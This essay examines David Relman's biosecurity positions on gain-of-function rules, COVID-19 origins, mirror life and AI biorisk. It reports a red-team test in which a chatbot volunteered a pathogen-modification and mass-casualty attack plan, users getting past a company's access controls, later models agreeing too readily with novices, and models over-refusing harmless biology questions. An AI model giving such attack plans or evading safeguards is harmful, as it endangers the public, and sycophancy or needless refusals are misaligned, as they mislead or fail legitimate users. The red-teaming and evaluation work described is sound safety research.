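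Several of Relman's proposals are now policy. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the rules apply across the government and are based on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. Researchers must weigh risks and benefits before they apply for money. A new government board will review projects that might be dangerous, so funders no longer assess their own grants alone. However, the board only makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which leaves in place part of the conflict of interest that Fukuyama described. It is also not clear that a government board counts as the panel of outside experts proposed in the 2022 article.

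The ban does not cover privately funded research. A working group will explore how to regulate it, which would probably require Congress to pass a law.

In another respect, the policy goes well beyond what Relman proposed in 2014. He wanted a narrow definition based on a combination of properties, and clear guidance about which similar experiments were acceptable. The new policy can prohibit work that enhances just one property. Forty projects that agencies paused in 2025 are still on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford and has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Huxiu reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. The American Society for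 Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

The policy also restricts work with foreign partners. The administration has urged other governments to adopt similar bans, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*. But Relman had asked for a collaborative effort, and cutting off funds to scientists in countries such as China makes collaboration harder.

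A separate proposal deals with accidents. In August the NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy to replace guidelines that go back nearly 50 years. It would cover all biohazards, not just genetically engineered material, and strengthen the local committees that review experiments. Public comment closed on 19 October.

### The origin of COVID-19

After the pandemic began, the debate about hypothetical accidents became a debate about whether one had happened. Relman joined it in November 2020 with an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. CISAC's *To stop the next pandemic, we need to unravel the origins* reprints the opening, in which he complained that politics and poorly supported assumptions had bogged down the search for the virus's origins. He asked for a neutral investigation with a wide range of experts, access to the relevant records and samples, and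 independent oversight.

Relman said the coronavirus's origin matters in practice because measures against another natural spillover, in which a virus passes from animals to people, would differ greatly from measures against another laboratory accident (CISAC, *David Relman on Investigating Origin of Coronavirus*).

In May 2021 he organised a letter to *Science* with 17 co-authors. In *Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021), they wrote that accidental release from a laboratory and natural spillover "both remain viable", without saying which was more likely. They criticised a joint study by China and the World Health Organization (WHO), which had given the possibility of a laboratory incident 4 of its 313 pages and called it "extremely unlikely". They asked for a transparent, data-driven inquiry with broad expertise, independent oversight and controls on conflicts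 of interest. They also asked health agencies and laboratories to open their records to the public. One signer, Ralph Baric, had done disputed experiments on coronaviruses.

Relman laid out the evidence in his testimony that July. For a natural origin, he cited the history of earlier outbreaks, the huge number of undiscovered bat viruses, the wildlife trade, and signs that people catch animal viruses more often than scientists had thought. For a laboratory origin, he noted that the closest known relatives of the virus came from bats more than 1,000 miles from Wuhan, while a laboratory in the city held one of the largest collections of such viruses. He also cited the nature of that laboratory's work, how often accidents happen at other laboratories, and the lack of openness. He called all of the evidence circumstantial and declined to give his own opinion.

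Relman considered some of the Wuhan laboratory's published work on hybrid coronaviruses unusually risky, but said that none of those viruses could plausibly be a recent ancestor of the pandemic virus. He also feared that scientists would never discuss "red lines" unless an inquiry forced them to. He may be right about how scientists behave, but the case for reviewing such experiments does not depend on how the pandemic began.

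Since then the evidence for a natural origin has become stronger, partly through the work of Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who had signed the letter. In *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Inside the market, samples that tested positive were concentrated where vendors sold live mammals. In a companion paper, Worobey and others argued from the virus's genomes that it had probably jumped to people at least twice, which is hard to explain by a single laboratory accident.

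Critics reply that doctors may have looked for early cases near the market, and that a crowded market can amplify an outbreak that began elsewhere. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market. But there is no comparable body of positive evidence for a laboratory origin. In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), a group of virologists similarly judged both routes plausible and the natural one better supported.

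American intelligence agencies are more divided. Bannan (2026) recounts in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important* that the FBI, the Department of Energy and, in 2025, the CIA have all leaned towards a laboratory origin, the CIA with low confidence.

The WHO's advisory group on new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. The records that Relman and his co-authors wanted opened are still largely closed. The letter's statement that both explanations were viable was fair in May 2021, but a natural origin now looks considerably more likely.

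### Mirror life

Relman wants scientists working on mirror life to stop before they create the first organism. Many of life's molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and specialists think it would take at least a decade.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Relman and 37 other scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling new evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image molecules, might grow in people, animals and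 plants without setting off the usual defences. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably struggle with it too.

Under Relman's tests, the case against making a mirror cell is stronger than the case against the H5N1 experiments. The organism does not exist in nature, existing countermeasures might fail against it, and scientists would lose little by not making it, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without a living mirror cell. The new US policy denies federal money to such research. Scientists disagree about the ban, and no government had passed a law against the work by September 2026, according to Huxiu.

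Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who writes on bioethics, questions how certain the danger is and whether governments could enforce a law against creating mirror life. The first doubt is reasonable, since all the evidence about mirror organisms is indirect, but Relman's case for waiting does not require certainty, because little would be lost by it. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a funding ban would not stop a privately financed laboratory or one in a country without such a ban.

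## How AI changes biological risk, and the safeguards Relman favours

In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired Relman to red-team a chatbot, which means trying to draw harmful behaviour from it before release. One evening, in his home office, the chatbot told him how to alter a well-known pathogen so that existing treatments would fail. It then gave him a plan for using the pathogen against the public, designed to cause as many casualties as possible and lower the attacker's chance of being caught. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. The New York Times reported his account in April 2026 in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

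He was especially disturbed that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", with a "deviousness and cunning" that he said he found chilling. Someone using a search engine has to know roughly what to look for, so a model that gives the next step unprompted could be more useful to an attacker who doesn't know it. The company added some guardrails after the test, but Relman thought they were insufficient.

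This is one expert's account of one model. A confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the model, and the newspaper left out the pathogen and other details at his request. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the instructions would have worked, though he is better placed than most people to judge. The test shows that a chatbot could produce a plan that alarmed a specialist. But it had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much further a real attacker would get with the chatbot than without it.

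### The contrast with Asilomar

Relman returned to the subject in a talk at the RAISE Health Symposium, a meeting on AI in medicine that Stanford University lists for 2 June 2026. According to a machine-generated summary of the talk, he contrasted AI with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA and favoured five safeguards: government rules, oversight by scientists, access controls, public deliberation, and slower deployment if policy cannot keep up. The summary is weak evidence of his exact position, but he has backed some of these ideas elsewhere under his own name.

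When biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another, some of them asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, later met at Asilomar in California to agree on how the work could safely resume, and the NIH issued guidelines the following year. Few laboratories could do the experiments then, and most of those depended on public grants.

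The strongest AI models come from private companies that compete with one another and don't need the NIH's money. Millions of people use these models, and a developer who posts one for anyone to download cannot take it back. An agreement among researchers would restrain much less of this activity than the 1975 agreement did of the research it covered.

### Chatbots and biological design models

Chatbots and biological design models create different risks. Chatbots learn mostly from text, and they can explain a paper, plan a project or suggest why an experiment failed. The worry is that they increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. Design models, which are mainly tools for experts, learn from biological data and propose new molecules or genomes. The concern with these is that they could make the worst possible attack worse. Pannu (2025) described this to Congress as raising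 "the ceiling of harm" in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. Pannu, of Johns Hopkins, was one of Relman's co-authors on the 2022 oversight proposals.

In July 2025 Relman signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, helped to organise. The signatories expected AI to lower the barriers for malicious people, and thought it could also make it possible to create pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. They called the timing uncertain but said this could become feasible within a few years without sufficient guardrails.

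The best demonstration of what design models can do comes from Stanford, Relman's university. Brian Hie, a computational biologist there, and his colleagues used a model called Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses. Phages don't infect people, and doctors may be able to use them against bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill.

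The experiment showed that an AI model can design a whole, working virus. It is much weaker evidence that a model could design one that causes a human pandemic. The phages were small and well understood, and Evo's developers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. A 2025 National Academies report, cited in WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026), found that substantial barriers still prevented people from using AI to design a pandemic pathogen from scratch.

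Design models have also been hard for outsiders to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and understanding little of the results. But these tools are becoming easier to use. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, expects people to ask AI agents, which will run the specialist tools and explain the output in plain language. A chatbot could then give a less skilled person some of the abilities that experts have now.

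### The case against alarm

Many scientists think warnings like Relman's overstate the danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They argued that a chatbot mostly repeats what is already on the internet, and that information is only an early step because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, a laboratory and practical skill. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

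Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether an amateur could take one apart and reassemble it. Motive also matters. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so lack of knowledge may not be what prevents most of them.

Restrictions on chatbots will also sometimes block legitimate medical questions, because the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen resist treatment overlaps with the knowledge that helps a doctor treat resistant infections. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues for giving at least as much attention to what AI can do for biosecurity. Pannu's examples of defensive uses include spotting outbreaks earlier and designing better respirators.

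Anthropic, Google and OpenAI told the *Times* that the chats it showed them lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, of Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need in order to act. The companies were responding to chats that other scientists, especially Kevin Esvelt of MIT, had supplied, not to Relman's test.

### What the uplift studies found

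The result that most unsettled the sceptics came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk. In spring 2025 it released a test of 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories, designed so that specialists could not simply look up the answers. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and beat 94% of them. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, had thought people could gain this knowledge only through years of practice.

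The test measures advice, not whether people can carry it out. Active Site, another non-profit, studied that step in a trial published in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks using either a mid-2025 chatbot or the internet without AI. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

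This is the best evidence for the sceptics, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect. About four or five people in each group succeeded, so only a very large advantage would have shown up clearly. The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, which could easily be chance.

Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 a chatbot could give better advice than most experts, but that beginners mostly couldn't use it. Someone who already works in a laboratory could probably get more from it. When Google and Anthropic had experts test two later models, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out details.

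Neither study measured help with planning, which troubled Relman most. The closest comparison is an older RAND Corporation experiment described by Peppin and colleagues. RAND randomly assigned 45 people of varying expertise to plan an attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and judges scored the plans. The chatbot groups did not score significantly higher. OpenAI also found no significant uplift from GPT-4 in a study of 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Those models were much weaker than the one Relman tested. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the transcripts for the *Times*, thought that logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack.

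### What has changed since

AI models have improved quickly since these experiments, so the Active Site result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. By September 2026 Anthropic was saying that its models from the previous year could not meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, but that its current models were more able to complete complex scientific work (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

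That month Anthropic also disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The users had evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts, though it could not tell whether anyone intended to make a weapon.

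*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company considered the cases evidence that states of concern run significant dual-use research programmes and routinely get around its access controls. The company did not present them as evidence of an imminent threat. The users were trained scientists, which fits the view that experts have more to gain from AI than beginners. The disclosure does not show how much Claude helped them.

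Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Respondents thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The controlled studies offer the least support for that part of the argument, at least for individuals, but they are also the most out of date.

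Relman's concern looks more reasonable now than it would have on the evidence of 2024, though his chatbot test adds little to the case for uplift. A stronger reason for concern is that advice is no longer scarce, so the main obstacles are practical skill and access to materials. Safeguards that keep those obstacles in place should be useful even if the sceptics are right about chatbots.

### Government rules and DNA screening

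The clearest rule that Relman supports is mandatory screening by companies that make genetic material to order. It concerns DNA rather than AI, but a design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into a physical molecule. Suppliers would have to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify that the customer had a legitimate use, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. Manufacturers of DNA-making machines would have similar duties.

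In June 2026 Relman signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation that asked Congress to require both. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, as did executives of companies that sell DNA. The signatories called the evidence on present-day AI risk "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

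The main objection to screening is that it can miss threats. In a 2025 *Science* paper, researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that suppliers' software did not reliably recognise them. They also developed a patch that improved detection. Software that looks for known threats may still overlook unfamiliar ones, a problem Relman had already seen in lists of dangerous organisms. In remarks quoted by WinBuzzer, he said that because screening may sometimes fail, "we must then have other points of control", and that AI companies would have to "step up".

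Cost is a weaker objection. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They also argue that a mandate would help responsible suppliers, whose competitors can now save money by not checking.

Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but no general federal requirement existed when Relman signed the letter. The May 2025 order that suspended dangerous gain-of-function research also gave the White House science office 90 days to replace the existing screening framework. In December 2025, Pannu testified that the replacement was well overdue. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening mandatory. California legislators have proposed a state version, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that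 rules that vary by state would be easy to avoid and calls for one federal standard with audits and penalties.

Rules for the AI models themselves are less developed. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests chatbots with the companies that make them, but this testing was still formally voluntary in September 2026. Pannu wants Congress to let CAISI define which biological design models are dangerous enough to need oversight, and to require it to update the definition at least every six months. Such frequent updates would address the common complaint that AI rules go out of date. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes a 15-page appendix of other legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

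### Controls on access and data

A company can limit what a model tells the general public and give verified researchers fuller answers. Esvelt wants the industry to withhold a wider range of biological information in this way. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's September report, would limit the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended tiered access to design models, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

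Such checks will burden honest scientists, particularly those at small or poorly known institutions, while a state programme has the resources to invent a respectable identity. Anthropic's cases show that determined users get past controls. Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, compared the safeguards on leading chatbots to "a flimsy wooden fence". Anyone can download most design models, and the controls do nothing about those.

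Restrictions on what AI models will answer may still stop the amateurs whom many security experts fear most, but each company still largely decides for itself which questions its models should refuse. Anthropic has tightened its restrictions on dual-use biology and admits that its models refuse some harmless questions as a result. Google told the *Times* that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious of the queries it had been shown, although a report at about that time found its latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts.

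Another approach is to control the data that design models learn from. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed keeping most biological data open and restricting only a narrow band of new data, such as detailed records of how changes in a pandemic virus's genes affect its ability to spread. Crook and Pannu (2026) set out five levels of control, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels. Approved researchers could analyse the most sensitive data on secure computers, much as researchers already do with confidential health records.

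Relman is not one of the proposal's 12 authors. They include Pannu, Inglesby and Cicero, who wrote the 2022 oversight article with him, and Imperiale, who debated him on the H5N1 papers. More than 100 researchers endorsed the underlying idea after a 2025 meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. It is unclear whether Relman was among them, and his support for DNA screening does not show that he was.

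Data controls cannot recall what is already public. Opponents also have a good argument in the 2006 report that Relman co-chaired, which is that open data helped laboratories respond quickly to SARS. The proposal's narrow scope partly addresses these objections. Pannu told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that, as of February 2026, there was no expert-backed official guidance on which data were too risky. Some developers voluntarily leave virus data out of training, but other people can add it to a downloadable model later.

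### Scientific oversight and public deliberation

Relman's chatbot test was a form of oversight by scientists. Specialists can recognise a dangerous answer that a software engineer would miss, and they can probe a model in ways that a fixed set of questions doesn't. But the company chose the tester, owned the results and decided what to fix. An expert who thinks the fixes are inadequate, as Relman did, has little power to delay the release and may not be free to name the product. Independent testers with the right to publish a general verdict, without the dangerous details, would be an improvement.

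Design models get less scrutiny than chatbots. Pannu told Congress that developers often release them without basic safety assessments. Laboratory rules have a related gap, because the NIH wrote its guidelines assuming that a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change. If a model proposes the whole design, someone has to decide when a biosafety expert must review it.

Relman's objection to consulting only scientists about gain-of-function research also applies to AI. Public deliberation could mean open hearings, or panels of ordinary citizens who hear from experts and advise on where to set limits. But discussing the threat in full may spread it. Esvelt and others worried that even news coverage could guide an attacker. Still, people can discuss who should have access to a powerful model, or how much medical progress they would give up for safety, without learning how to carry out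 an attack.

So far the deliberation has mostly been among professionals. The 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting published proposals supported by at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In August 2026 the National Academy of Medicine brought together experts from science, government and industry for two days to consider the next decade of AI-enabled biology, according to its *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology*. Both meetings drew on a wider range of expertise than the original Asilomar meeting, but neither let the general public make decisions.

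### Slower deployment

The last safeguard on the list is for developers to slow down if policy cannot keep up. A company might delay a whole model, or release it with its more dangerous biological abilities switched off until outside testers were satisfied. The second option would take much less away from users, since most chatbot users never need advanced virology.

Delay also harms people if a model would have helped researchers find a drug or health officials notice an outbreak. A company that waits may lose ground to competitors that don't, including those abroad. Somebody also has to judge when policy has caught up, or a temporary delay could last indefinitely. These objections are stronger against holding back an entire model than against withholding a few hazardous functions.

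The 2014 pause on gain-of-function experiments, which Relman supported, was comparatively simple because the government funded the work and could withhold the money. It does not have that leverage over a privately funded AI company. The Trump administration has generally pushed for faster AI development, and it had cut back oversight of AI's risks by the time the *Times* published Relman's account. Several senior biosecurity officials had left without being replaced, although the White House said that staff at several agencies were still working on biodefence. Kaelber (2026) observes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic's September disclosure added to the argument over whether to slow AI down.
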